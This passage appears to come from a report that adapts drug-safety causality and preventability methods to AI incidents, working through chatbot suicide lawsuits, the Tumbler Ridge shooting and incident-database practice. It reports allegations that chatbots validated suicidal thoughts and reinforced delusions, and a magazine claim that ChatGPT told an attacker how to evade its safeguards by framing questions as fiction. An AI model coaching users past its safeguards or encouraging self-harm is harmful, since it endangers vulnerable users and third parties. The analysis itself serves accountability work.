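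One different answer early in a flowchart can send two raters down different paths, even though a flowchart leaves less room for personal judgment. Raters disagreed most about how likely it was that something other than the drug explained the event. They also disliked being steered towards "probable" when they thought a case was "definite", and they didn't know how to continue if the patient had died.

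The sample was small, so the true kappa for WHO-UMC could plausibly lie between 0.43 and 0.80. Its kappa was lower in a Brazilian study, *Imputation of adverse drug reactions* (Varallo, Planeta and colleagues, 2017), in which four judges applied ten methods to 44 cases. WHO-UMC tied for the best score at only 0.36, while Liverpool got 0.29 and Naranjo 0.20. Three of the judges were pharmacy students, so inexperience may partly explain the lower agreement.

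The labels also mean different things on different scales. Gallagher and colleagues' investigators made 280 assessments of the new cases with each tool, rating 133 "definite" with Liverpool and 4 with Naranjo. Readers would learn very little from an AI incident entry that called causation "probable" without naming the scale.

### Automated assessment

The US Food and Drug Administration received more than two million reports of suspected harms in 2025, far more than experts can assess one by one. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (October 2026) tested a system in which four AI agents divide the work of assessing each report. The first searches the medical literature, the second checks the drug's label, the third decides whether a doctor could observe the event, and the fourth reasons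 about the case as a whole.

The researchers compared its results with expert Naranjo assessments of 1,562 drug-event pairs from 215 reports. The final categories matched in 79.4 percent of pairs, with a kappa of 0.587. At their best, earlier language-model systems had matched experts in 63 to 72 percent of cases, though on different data.

A junior assessor, not the system, assigned the scores after reading the agents' reasoning. The same person had apparently drafted the expert scores that served as the standard, which could easily inflate the agreement. One report also supplied 371 of the 1,562 pairs. The test shows that AI can prepare a useful case summary, but it provides much less evidence about whether AI could replace the assessor.

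Agreement was again weakest on alternative causes, with a kappa of 0.269. On that question, the agents' analyses led to scores below the experts' far more often than above them. Nobody knows which scores were right, because the standard for comparison was expert opinion, not the true cause.

The experts' own ratings are perhaps more useful for AI incidents. They judged 867 pairs "doubtful", 685 "possible", 10 "probable" and none "definite". Both the experts and the AI-assisted assessor scored five of the ten questions zero in every case, because reports seldom contain details such as blood levels or the result of restarting a drug. News stories about AI are unlikely to contain better evidence, so an editor who graded causation honestly would probably rate most entries "possible" or "unassessable".

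### *Garcia* and *Raine*

Two lawsuits have shaped public discussion of whether chatbots contribute to suicides. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed dangerous chatbots and marketed them to children, and that her son's conversations with them led to his suicide. The company argued chiefly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, a defence that would apply whether or not the output had contributed to the death.

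In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle this and several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Neither the ruling nor the settlement tested the causal claim.

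The other case concerns Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that they allege ChatGPT's advice led to his death. They also say it validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help.

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that a full reading of the chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

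These claims conflict less directly than they seem to, because a person with serious risk factors might still have survived if a particular conversation hadn't happened. Earlier suicidal thoughts make it more likely that he would have died anyway, but they don't prove it, since most people who have such thoughts do not die by suicide. They may also have made him more susceptible to what the chatbot wrote, in which case they belong to the same sufficient set as the conversations. The referrals to help don't settle whether the chatbot contributed either, because the same chat history could also contain encouragement.

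OpenAI also argued, as an alternative, that to the extent the death had a cause, one cause was the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Radio Royal's *OpenAI denies allegations ChatGPT is responsible for teenager's death*, a repost of a Sky News story. That argument is about responsibility, because if misusing ChatGPT contributed to a death, ChatGPT was still part of the chain of events. It isn't an admission, since OpenAI made it only as an alternative.

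*Raine* is now one of the coordinated cases in San Francisco. In February 2026 a court joined twelve suits against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and contributed to users' psychological decline. In August the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

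More suits followed in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes four new private cases that the plaintiffs' lawyers expect to join the San Francisco proceeding, along with separate suits by eight state attorneys general. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state could probably prove that without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a win for the states would not establish causation in *Raine*.

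### Applying the drug criteria after a death

Some of the drug-safety criteria, such as timing, are easy to apply to these cases. A chat log records when each message was sent, to the minute, but the last message before a death may be the wrong thing to look at. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that mental health risk from chatbots develops over days or weeks and rarely appears at a single tipping point. An assessor should therefore check whether suicidal thoughts began or grew worse after heavy use started. School records, messages to friends and medical notes can help establish what the person was like before then.

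The search for other causes also applies to AI systems, although it is the hardest part of the assessment. The assessor needs the same records, which families may not want to release. Hours of use or numbers of messages are rough counterparts to dose. Rising use is ambiguous, though, because people may turn to a chatbot more as they get worse.

Most of the evidence from stopping and restarting chatbot use is lost after a death. A log may show that the person improved during a two-week break from the chatbot and worsened after returning to it, but the reason for the break, such as a holiday with family, may explain the improvement. Clinicians can learn more from a living patient. In the case of drug-induced psychosis mentioned above, they judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. They can also observe what happens after restricting a patient's access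 during an acute illness, but deliberately restoring access to see whether the delusions return would be unethical.

The placebo question and the blood-level question have no useful counterpart. If the death is the event being assessed, questions 3, 4, 6 and 7 of the Naranjo scale must score zero. Even if every other answer points to the chatbot, the total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1, or 8, so a chatbot-related death can never be rated "definite", however strong the evidence is. This limit comes from the questionnaire and isn't evidence in the company's favour.

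A realistic score is much lower. Suppose that the death followed chatbot use (+2), official records confirm the death (+1), and assessors can answer only one of the remaining questions, question 5, which asks about other causes. The total is 2, or "possible", if they decide that another cause could have been enough on its own, and 5, or "probable", if they decide that none could. Assessors agree least on question 5, and it is also the point on which the two sides in *Raine* disagree most sharply.

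The drug scales also leave out the best evidence in these cases, the chat log. Naranjo has no question about conversations because taking a drug doesn't produce a transcript. A chat log may show that an idea first appeared in the chatbot's reply and that the user later repeated it or acted on it. Or it may show that the user arrived with the idea and kept rejecting the chatbot's attempts to change the subject. A scale for AI incidents should include a question about what the conversation shows, and assessors should answer it from the full log, not from excerpts published by either side.

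### Deaths expected by coincidence

Timing is weak evidence when a product has an enormous number of users. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. The World Health Organization estimated about 727,000 suicides worldwide in 2021, or roughly 9 per 100,000 people. If the same rate applied to OpenAI's users, and its products had no effect on anyone's risk, the expected number of suicides among them would be

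1,200,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 108,000 a year,

or about 2,100 a week. Most of those people would have used the product within days of their deaths. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000, the figure would be about 3,200 a week. The real rate among users is unknown, since they differ from the general population in age, country and health.

A more demanding version counts only people who had mentioned suicide to the chatbot. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users expressed suicidal thoughts to it each week. If that share still holds for 1.2 billion people, it amounts to 1.8 million. Suppose their risk of suicide is 20 times the global average, or 180 per 100,000 a year. That multiplier is only an assumption, but it would mean

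1,800,000 × 180 / 100,000 / 52 ≈ 62 deaths a week

within about a week of such a conversation, even if the chatbot were harmless. Journalists and lawyers could find many tragic cases with the right timing whether or not chatbots contribute to suicide.

The calculation doesn't rule out that chatbots contribute to deaths. If they raised users' risk by 5 percent, about 5,400 more people would die each year, and nobody would notice the increase by reading individual stories. The calculation also doesn't show that any particular death was a coincidence. Unlike a log about homework, a log full of encouragement is evidence that the chatbot contributed, even if both logs end on the day the user died.

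### From relative risk to the probability of causation

A good study of many people can sometimes be turned into an estimate for one of them. Relative risk, or RR, is the risk among people who used a product divided by the risk among comparable people who did not. If RR is above 1, the probability that the product caused the harm in one exposed person is estimated as

(RR − 1) / RR.

Suppose a group of users would have had 100 deaths without the product. With an RR of 1.5 there are 150 deaths, of which 50 are extra. A death chosen at random therefore has a 50 in 150 chance of being one of the extra ones.

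| Relative risk | Deaths instead of 100 | Extra deaths | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 300 | 75% |

Some US courts have used an RR above 2 as a guide to whether a product more likely than not caused an injury, because the probability of causation passes 50 percent at that point. A product with an RR of 1.5 can still cause thousands of deaths, even though no single family could prove its case this way. The example of the grandparents and the voice clone uses the same formula, with an RR of 3.

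The formula depends on the relative risk being causal, and distress could easily distort it. Suppose distressed people have ten times the suicide risk of others and make up 30 percent of heavy chatbot users but only 10 percent of everyone else. Even if chatbots have no effect, the heavy users' risk will be (0.3 × 10 + 0.7) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.9), or about 1.95, times everyone else's. The formula would then give a 49 percent probability of causation when the true figure is zero. To avoid this error, researchers would have to measure distress before the heavy use began and compare people who were equally distressed.

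The formula also assumes that the product never prevents deaths. Suppose a chatbot prevents 30 of the 100 deaths by persuading some people to get help, but causes 30 others. The total is still 100, RR is 1, and the formula gives zero, even though the chatbot caused 30 percent of the deaths that occurred. This is a realistic concern because trials have found benefits for people with milder problems. Timing causes a similar error. If a chatbot brings forward a death that would have happened six months later, a study that counts deaths over a whole year will not show an extra death.

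An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose chatbots raise the risk sixfold for people prone to delusions, who would account for 10 of the 100 deaths without chatbots, and have no effect on anyone else. There would be 60 deaths in that group and 90 among the rest, for an overall RR of 1.5. The formula would give 33 percent for everyone, but the correct figure would be 83 percent for someone prone to delusions and zero for anyone else. An expert witness would need the person's medical history and chat log to decide which figure applied.

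## Assessing claims that the harm could have been prevented

Even when an AI system clearly contributed to a death, it may be unclear whether anyone could have prevented it. An editor judges causation by imagining the same events without the system, but judges prevention by leaving the system in place and imagining that someone had taken an extra step, such as adding a warning or calling the police.

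The claim that an AI system helped cause a harm can be true without the claim that its maker could have prevented it, and vice versa. Suppose a man keeps his diary in a chatbot app and writes there that he is going to burn down his former employer's warehouse. The chatbot gives him no help or encouragement, and he would have started the fire without it. A call from the app's maker to the police might still have stopped him.

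Medicine has many examples of harm that a substance caused but that staff could not have prevented. In *Differences between Drug-Induced and Contrast Media-Induced Adverse Reactions*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2015) reviewed 266 suspected reactions to contrast media, the dyes injected before some scans, at a hospital in South Korea. They judged only three preventable. Most of the reactions were of a type that doctors can't predict from the dose or from how the substance normally acts, so the staff had little reason to expect them.

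A claim that a harm could have been prevented is useful only if it is about a specific step that somebody could realistically have taken. Without that requirement, every harm that an AI system caused would count as preventable, because someone could have left the system switched off.

### What the claim has to state

Nobody can check the claim that "better safeguards" would have prevented a harm, because it doesn't identify a safeguard. To be specific enough to assess, a claim has to state:

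- the measure
- who could have taken it
- what they knew at the time
- how often the measure works
- what else it would have changed

In the invented Fennick case, suppose the daughter says that the supermarket should have stopped its chatbot from recommending potassium salt to people with kidney disease. Fennick could have built a filter to do this, but it would have worked only if her father had told the chatbot about his kidneys. If he hadn't, Fennick would have needed to warn everyone who asked about salt substitutes.

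If one in five kidney patients heeds such a warning, it would have had a 20 percent chance of changing what he bought. It would also have put some healthy customers off a product that can lower blood pressure. The daughter may still be right that Fennick should have shown the warning, since an easy measure can be worth taking even if it usually fails. But the claim that Fennick should have warned him is much easier to support than the claim that a warning would have saved him.

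### The Schumock-Thornton criteria

Hospital pharmacists have a standard checklist for preventability, which Glen Schumock and James Thornton published in 1992. It has seven questions:

1. Was the drug inappropriate for the patient's condition?
2. Was the dose, route or frequency wrong for the patient's age, weight or disease?
3. Did staff fail to carry out a necessary blood-level check or other laboratory test?
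4. Did the patient have a history of allergy or earlier reactions to the drug?
5. Was a drug interaction involved?
6. Did a test show a toxic level of the drug in the blood?
7. Did the patient fail to take the drug as directed?

A single "yes" answer classes the reaction as preventable. Ryu and colleagues applied these criteria to their contrast-media cases and to 328 suspected reactions to other drugs. They classed 32 of the 328 (9.8 percent) as preventable. Their two reviewers agreed closely, with an agreement score of 0.917 for the drug cases, though this score may cover more than the preventability ratings.

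Reviewers probably agree more easily on these questions because most concern facts in the patient's file. But reviewers using the checklist look for lapses in care and known risks, and have to assume that avoiding them would have prevented the reaction. Suppose a doctor skips a kidney test, the patient has a reaction, and a later test shows that the kidneys were healthy. A reviewer would answer "yes" to question 3, even though doing the test would not have prevented the reaction.

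An AI version would have the same strength and weakness. An editor could check documents to see whether the company had ignored an earlier report of the same failure, skipped a test that its own policy required, or sold the system for a use it had advised against. Any of these would show that someone had an opportunity to act, but the editor would still need evidence that acting would have prevented the harm.

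### Hospital deaths and the reviewers who judged them

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year. The estimate relied on doctors who had read patients' records and judged which injuries were preventable. According to *How many deaths are due to medical error*, the original studies did not define a preventable event, and nobody had formally tested whether those judgments were reliable.

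In 2001, Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer had 14 internists complete 383 reviews of the records of 111 patients who had died at seven Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, according to *Errors in the report on medical errors* (2001). KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes* gives the main results. The reviewers rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable with optimal care, and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable. But they estimated that only about 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived for three months or more in good cognitive health.

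The estimate fell partly because many of the patients were already very ill, so better care might have given them only days or weeks. It also fell because the reviewers disagreed. Suppose that for each of 100 deaths, one doctor in ten would call it preventable and the other nine would say it definitely was not. About ten deaths will be labelled preventable if one doctor reviews each death, but none will be if a panel of ten votes on each. The number of deaths labelled preventable therefore depends on how many doctors review each one, even when the patients and their care are the same.

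Some experts were unconvinced. A commentary in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), suggested that the reviewers may have unconsciously wanted to show that the problem was smaller than people claimed, since the earlier figures had made doctors look bad. It also pointed out that the 6 percent was close to the 8 percent found by an earlier study. Hayward did not think the result excused hospitals, and said in *Patient safety alert* that it "generally supports the notion that there is a big problem".

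The study doesn't provide a rate that applies to AI incidents, but it shows how much wording matters, since 22.7 percent and 0.5 percent both answer the question of how many deaths were preventable. A claim that a chatbot company could have prevented a suicide must be equally precise about the outcome, because a referral to a helpline might delay a crisis by one night or end it for good.

### Judging a decision after learning the outcome

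Hayward and Hofer's reviewers knew that every patient had died. Knowing an outcome makes it look more predictable than it was, an effect called hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Readers who didn't know the result put the chance of a British victory at about one in three. Readers who were told that the British had won, but were asked to judge as if they didn't know, put it at more than half.

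In 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested a case closer to an AI lawsuit. Some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24 percent thought the risk justified it. Others saw the same evidence but were also told that the flood had happened, and 57 percent of them found the city negligent for not taking the precaution. Warning people about hindsight did not remove the effect.

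Outcome bias, which is slightly different, makes a decision look worse because it turned out badly, even to someone who accepts that the odds were the same. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rated a surgeon's decision to operate higher when the patient survived than when the patient died, although they had the same information about the risks. Expertise doesn't seem to protect against this. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists reviewed cases that were identical except for how badly the patient was hurt. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care fell by 31 percentage points.

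Nearly everyone who writes about an AI incident knows how it ended, which can make the harm seem easier to prevent than it was. The best remedy is to have reviewers who don't know the outcome assess the evidence alongside similar cases in which no harm occurred. A company could do this with conversations it had flagged, but a database editor usually can't, because harmless conversations rarely become public.

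### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students, a teacher's aide and herself at the local secondary school, according to a Canadian Press story in the Lethbridge Herald (2026).

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and staff had then reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). They had not seen "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for telling the police. The attacker later used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

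Most of what happened between the flag and the ban is disputed or unknown. British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the review team had recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership had refused. Weichel (2026) notes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that no court has tested that allegation. OpenAI also turned down the province's request for the chats.

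A few days later, the magazine Mother Jones reported that, in the chats, ChatGPT had told the attacker how to get around its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out that the magazine did not describe its sources. If the magazine's account is accurate, it bears on whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack, which is a separate question from whether a phone call would have stopped it.

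Early coverage also left some confusion about who knew what. A Wall Street Journal headline said that OpenAI employees had "raised alarms", but they had done so only inside the company. In February an RCMP spokesman called the headline "somewhat misleading", according to another story in the Lethbridge Herald (2026). A reader who took the headline to mean that police had been warned would have blamed the wrong organisation.

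British Columbia's chief coroner announced an inquest in March. It will consider how the attacker obtained guns, how public services identify people in crisis, and how AI companies share information with the police. The Canadian Press' *Focus on mental health, public safety at inquest into Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that the timing depends on other investigations. The inquest does not seem to have produced any findings yet. Inquests in the province establish facts without assigning fault, as the B.C. government (2025) explained when it announced a different inquest.

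### Whether a phone call would have worked

The province's complaint states that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". The measure and the company that could have taken it are clear. But only part of what OpenAI's reviewers knew is public, and nobody has published evidence on how often such calls prevent harm.

O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI would refer the account to police under its newer rules. The company had loosened its criteria because a user might be dangerous without discussing a target, method and time. The letter is good evidence that a different rule was feasible, but weaker evidence that reviewers should have called the police in June 2025, because OpenAI wrote it knowing about the shooting. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police, but the apology does not show that he believed a call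 would have stopped the attack.

A call to the police would have prevented the shooting only if they had acted on it and the effect of their action had lasted eight months. If there was a 40 percent chance that they would have done more than file the report, and a 30 percent chance that their action would then have prevented the attack, the call had a 12 percent chance of success (0.4 × 0.3). More optimistic figures of 80 and 60 percent give a 48 percent chance, and more pessimistic ones of 20 and 10 percent give 2 percent. All three estimates are compatible with the claim that a call "could have prevented" the shooting, but even the highest is too low to support "would have prevented".

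These figures are based on a case in which OpenAI had already flagged the account. A lawmaker considering future attackers can't assume that will happen. If OpenAI would flag and refer only half of such users, the 12 percent falls to 6 percent. Flagging may be the weakest step. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

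The attack may also have been preventable even if any single measure would probably have failed. OpenAI asked a US court to dismiss the families' claims, arguing that the case belongs in British Columbia because it involves the province's police, mental-health care, gun regulation and schools. Suppose each of those four had an independent 30 percent chance of preventing the attack. Each could truthfully argue that its own action would probably have failed, but the chance that at least one would have succeeded is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76 percent.

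### The false alarms from the same rule

A rule that would have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker would also catch many people who are not planning an attack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that users discuss violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts, as well as potentially dangerous ones.

Suppose 10 users a year plan a mass killing and discuss it with a chatbot, while a million others write something that looks similar. Under a strict rule, police receive referrals for 2 of the planners and 0.05 percent of the others. Under a loose rule, they receive referrals for 5 of the planners and 1 percent of the others. As before, each correct referral has a 12 percent chance of preventing an attack.

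| Rule | Planners referred | Others referred | Attacks prevented per year | False alarms per attack prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 500 | 0.24 | about 2,100 |
| Loose | 5 | 10,000 | 0.60 | about 16,700 |

Moving from the strict rule to the loose one adds 9,500 false alarms and prevents 0.36 more attacks, or about 26,400 false alarms for each additional attack prevented. The inputs are invented, but mass killers are so rare that false alarms will vastly outnumber real plans under almost any inputs.

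Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the police do. Two thousand short conversations might be justified if they saved eight lives, but armed visits to that many people in distress could get someone killed. Some false alarms would also be useful, because a person who isn't planning a massacre may still be threatening a former partner. But users who fear being reported to the police may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and it would then have no chance to persuade them to get help. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reported that experts urged caution about a new reporting law. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Geist (2026) argued for more openness from AI companies instead of wider reporting to the police.

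OpenAI has some of the real figures that could replace invented ones. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister asked the company in March to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. If OpenAI published how many of the flagged users it would have reported to the police under its new rules, and what became of them, outsiders could estimate the false alarms directly instead of judging the rules by one well-known case.

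So far OpenAI has published much less. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. At that pace it would make at least 800 a year, which is closer to the strict rule in the table than to the loose one. The total doesn't show how many of the referred users were dangerous.

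### How the AIID recorded the shooting

*Incident 1375* in the AI Incident Database has 45 reports attached. Its title begins "OpenAI Allegedly Did Not Alert RCMP After ChatGPT Flagged Violent Chats" and goes on to mention the school shooting. "Allegedly" is no longer needed, because OpenAI has admitted that it didn't alert the RCMP. The title sensibly leaves open whether an alert would have prevented the shooting.

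According to their note, the editors included the case because of the reported flagging and escalation process. This reason fits the but-for test awkwardly, because the shooting would have happened in the same way if OpenAI had never had an automated flagging system. The case qualifies only because the AIID's test also covers omissions, which turns a test of what caused the harm into a test of whether it could have been prevented.

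Including the case is defensible, since the failure to alert the police is a matter of public interest. But the entry lists ChatGPT as an implicated system, so a researcher who counts deaths to which ChatGPT allegedly contributed will probably include these eight victims. The evidence OpenAI has released supports only a claim about a missed chance to prevent their deaths.

### Near harm and built-in safeguards

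The AIID also records near harms, which are harms that something outside the AI system prevented. Paeth and colleagues give the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, where only traffic conditions prevented a crash. Atherton and McGregor usually exclude cases in which a built-in safeguard worked as designed. An event is a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerously moving robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

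Without this exclusion, every dangerous request that a chatbot refused could count as an incident, even though the safeguard worked. The exclusion is harder to apply when the safeguard is a person. The guide's definition of an AI system can include human operators and a company's procedures, so OpenAI's reviewers might count as part of the system, while a police officer would not. In that case, a plot that the reviewers stopped by closing an account would stay out of the database, but one that the police stopped might be admitted if ChatGPT had helped to plan it.

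The exclusion also hides how well safeguards work. Suppose company A's robots make 100 dangerous movements a year and an automatic shutdown stops 95 of them. Company B's robots make only 5 and have no automatic shutdown. In each of the remaining cases, either a worker steps in or someone gets hurt, so both companies have five incidents. An analyst can't tell from the database that A's robots make 20 times as many dangerous movements, or that B could learn from A's shutdown system.

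US aviation rules require an aircraft's operator to report certain alerts from the onboard system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, even though the system has worked as designed. Investigators want to know how the two aircraft came so close. An AI incident database couldn't collect every case of a model refusing a request, but it could accept reports of a safeguard that stopped a serious harm at the last moment.

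### Claims of harms averted

Companies have a good reason to publicise the harms they say they averted. Like critics who say a measure would have prevented harm, they may overstate how much a measure achieved, so their claims need the same five details as claims about missed prevention.

In 2026 OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old Florida man who had described to ChatGPT a plan to kill his former girlfriend. According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today story, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office in May, and police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, written death threats and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years of probation.

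OpenAI's referral evidently helped prompt the investigation, and it may well have saved the woman's life. But the guilty plea establishes stalking and threats and doesn't show that the man would have killed her. The South Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that the man told ChatGPT he had bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. The man also wrote that he would kill her by the end of the month. If he wrote that in March, as the article indicates, his deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the messages.

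She might also have gone to the police without OpenAI's help. He had been harassing her by phone, text and social media, and she had saved many of the messages. An editor could fairly write that OpenAI's report led to an investigation and an arrest. The claim that OpenAI prevented a murder would need at least as much hedging as the claim that it could have prevented a shooting.

Claims based on large numbers are easier to inflate. Suppose a vendor claims that its AI software saved a bank £1 million by blocking 2,000 suspicious payments of £500 each. If only 600 of the payments were fraudulent, and the bank's old rules would have caught 400 of those, the software prevented 200 frauds worth £100,000. It also held up 1,400 legitimate payments. Some of the fraudsters it stopped may have tried another bank.

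A bank can test such a claim by letting a small random sample of flagged payments go through, refunding any victims and counting the frauds. A company can't run that test on threats of murder, but it can at least publish how many users it flagged, how many it referred to the police, what the police found and how many referrals were mistaken. Without these figures, an editor should attribute the claim to the company and leave it out of any count of harms averted.

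### Proposed fields for an incident record

The following proposed fields are not part of any existing database. Editors would fill them in only when a source claims that a measure would have prevented the harm. The last column shows how editors might fill them in for Tumbler Ridge.

| Field | What the editor records | Tumbler Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | The specific step | Referring the account to the RCMP in June 2025 |
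| Actor | Who could have taken it | OpenAI |
| Claimant | Who says it would have worked | British Columbia says it could have |
| Knowledge | What the actor knew at the time | An automated flag and a staff review; full chats not public |
| Effectiveness | Evidence that the measure works | None published |
| Other effects | Costs, false alarms and benefits | More referrals of harmless users; number unknown |
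| Status of the omission | Alleged, admitted, found or disputed | Admitted |
| Status of the effect | Alleged, admitted, found or disputed | Alleged |

The two status fields are separate because OpenAI has admitted that it didn't call the police but has not admitted that a call would have prevented the shooting.

For near harms, another field could record whether a built-in safeguard, a person outside the system, or luck stopped the event. Including events that a built-in safeguard stopped in a company's incident count could discourage it from reporting them, so editors could keep these events on a separate list.

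If the Tumbler Ridge inquest finds that a referral would probably have led the police to prevent the attack, the editor should change the status of the effect to "found". A recommendation that AI companies report more users would not be enough, because the inquest could recommend a measure for future cases without deciding that it would have prevented this attack.

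## Finding patterns in many unverified reports

Drug regulators rarely learn whether a medicine caused the harm in any one report. They look for harms that appear unusually often in reports about one product, then use other kinds of studies to find out why. AI incident databases now hold enough entries to make similar counting attractive to researchers, but the databases lack much of the information that makes it work for drugs.

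### From reports to signals

The FDA has collected about 24 million reports since 1969, according to agency slides. It never hears about many events, and it receives duplicate reports of others, such as when a patient and the manufacturer both report the same reaction. Lakhan (2026) describes a public dashboard, introduced in March 2026, that lets anyone search the reports almost as soon as they arrive. The dashboard also makes the reports easier to misread, and the FDA warns users against judging the likelihood of a side effect from the number of reports.

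Analysts look for signals, which are patterns in reports that justify investigation but don't establish a cause. Under an archived FDA draft guidance, analysts first assemble similar reports into a series, then search the whole database for unusual pairs of products and harms, and then decide which of them deserve follow-up. Safety studies, patient registries and surveys come after that.

### The reporting odds ratio

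The search for unusual pairs starts with a two-by-two table. Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about a fictional drug, Velotrine, and a million about all other drugs.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Velotrine | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other drugs | c = 10,000 | d = 990,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is

(a/b) / (c/d) = (40/960) / (10,000/990,000) ≈ 4.1.

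The odds that a report mentions liver failure are about four times as high for Velotrine as for other drugs. Chance could account for some of that. The usual 95 percent confidence interval runs from the ratio divided by exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)) to the ratio multiplied by it. That factor is 1.37 here, so the interval is 3.0 to 5.7. Many analysts flag a pair if the lower end is above 1 and at least three reports mention the pair.

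The proportional reporting ratio compares shares instead of odds. Here it is (40/1,000) / (10,000/1,000,000), or 4.0. It is easier to explain than the odds ratio and almost equal to it when the harm is rare. Bayesian shrinkage measures pull ratios based on few reports towards 1, so that a drug with two reports and a ratio of 50 doesn't rank above a well-documented signal.

None of these measures gives the risk of taking Velotrine, because the table doesn't include anyone who took it and reported nothing. The 40 cases could have come from 10,000 patients or 10 million. The ratio can also change when the risk does not. If 500 of the other 960 Velotrine reports were about a hard-to-open cap, and the manufacturer fixes the cap, b falls to 460 and the ratio rises to 8.6, even though the drug damages no more livers than before. A television programme that doubled the number of liver reports about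 Velotrine would have nearly the same effect.

Raw counts are even weaker evidence. Red yeast rice, a supplement taken to lower cholesterol, contains a substance chemically identical to the drug lovastatin. Banach and Norata (2023), in *Rhabdomyolysis or Severe Acute Hepatitis*, found 4 FDA drug reports of rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, in people taking the supplement and 238 in people taking lovastatin. They concluded that the reaction is extremely rare with the supplement compared with statins such as lovastatin. The counts alone can't support that conclusion. If lovastatin had about 60 times as many users, the rates would be about the same, and people may be less likely to report a reaction to a drug regulator when they were taking a supplement. The monitoring data they cite on how many supplement users had side effects are better evidence.

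A count of reports is more useful when the number of users is known. Banach and Norata also describe cerivastatin, another cholesterol drug. Doctors and others reported 437 US cases of rhabdomyolysis, 52 of them fatal, among about 700,000 users. That is about 1 user in 1,600, and if the reports were accurate, the true rate was at least that high, since any unreported cases would raise it. The manufacturer withdrew the drug worldwide in 2001.

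### Following up a signal

A signal should lead to a study that includes people who were not harmed. The FDA publishes a quarterly list of potential signals it is evaluating, and states that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the agency has found that the drug has the risk.

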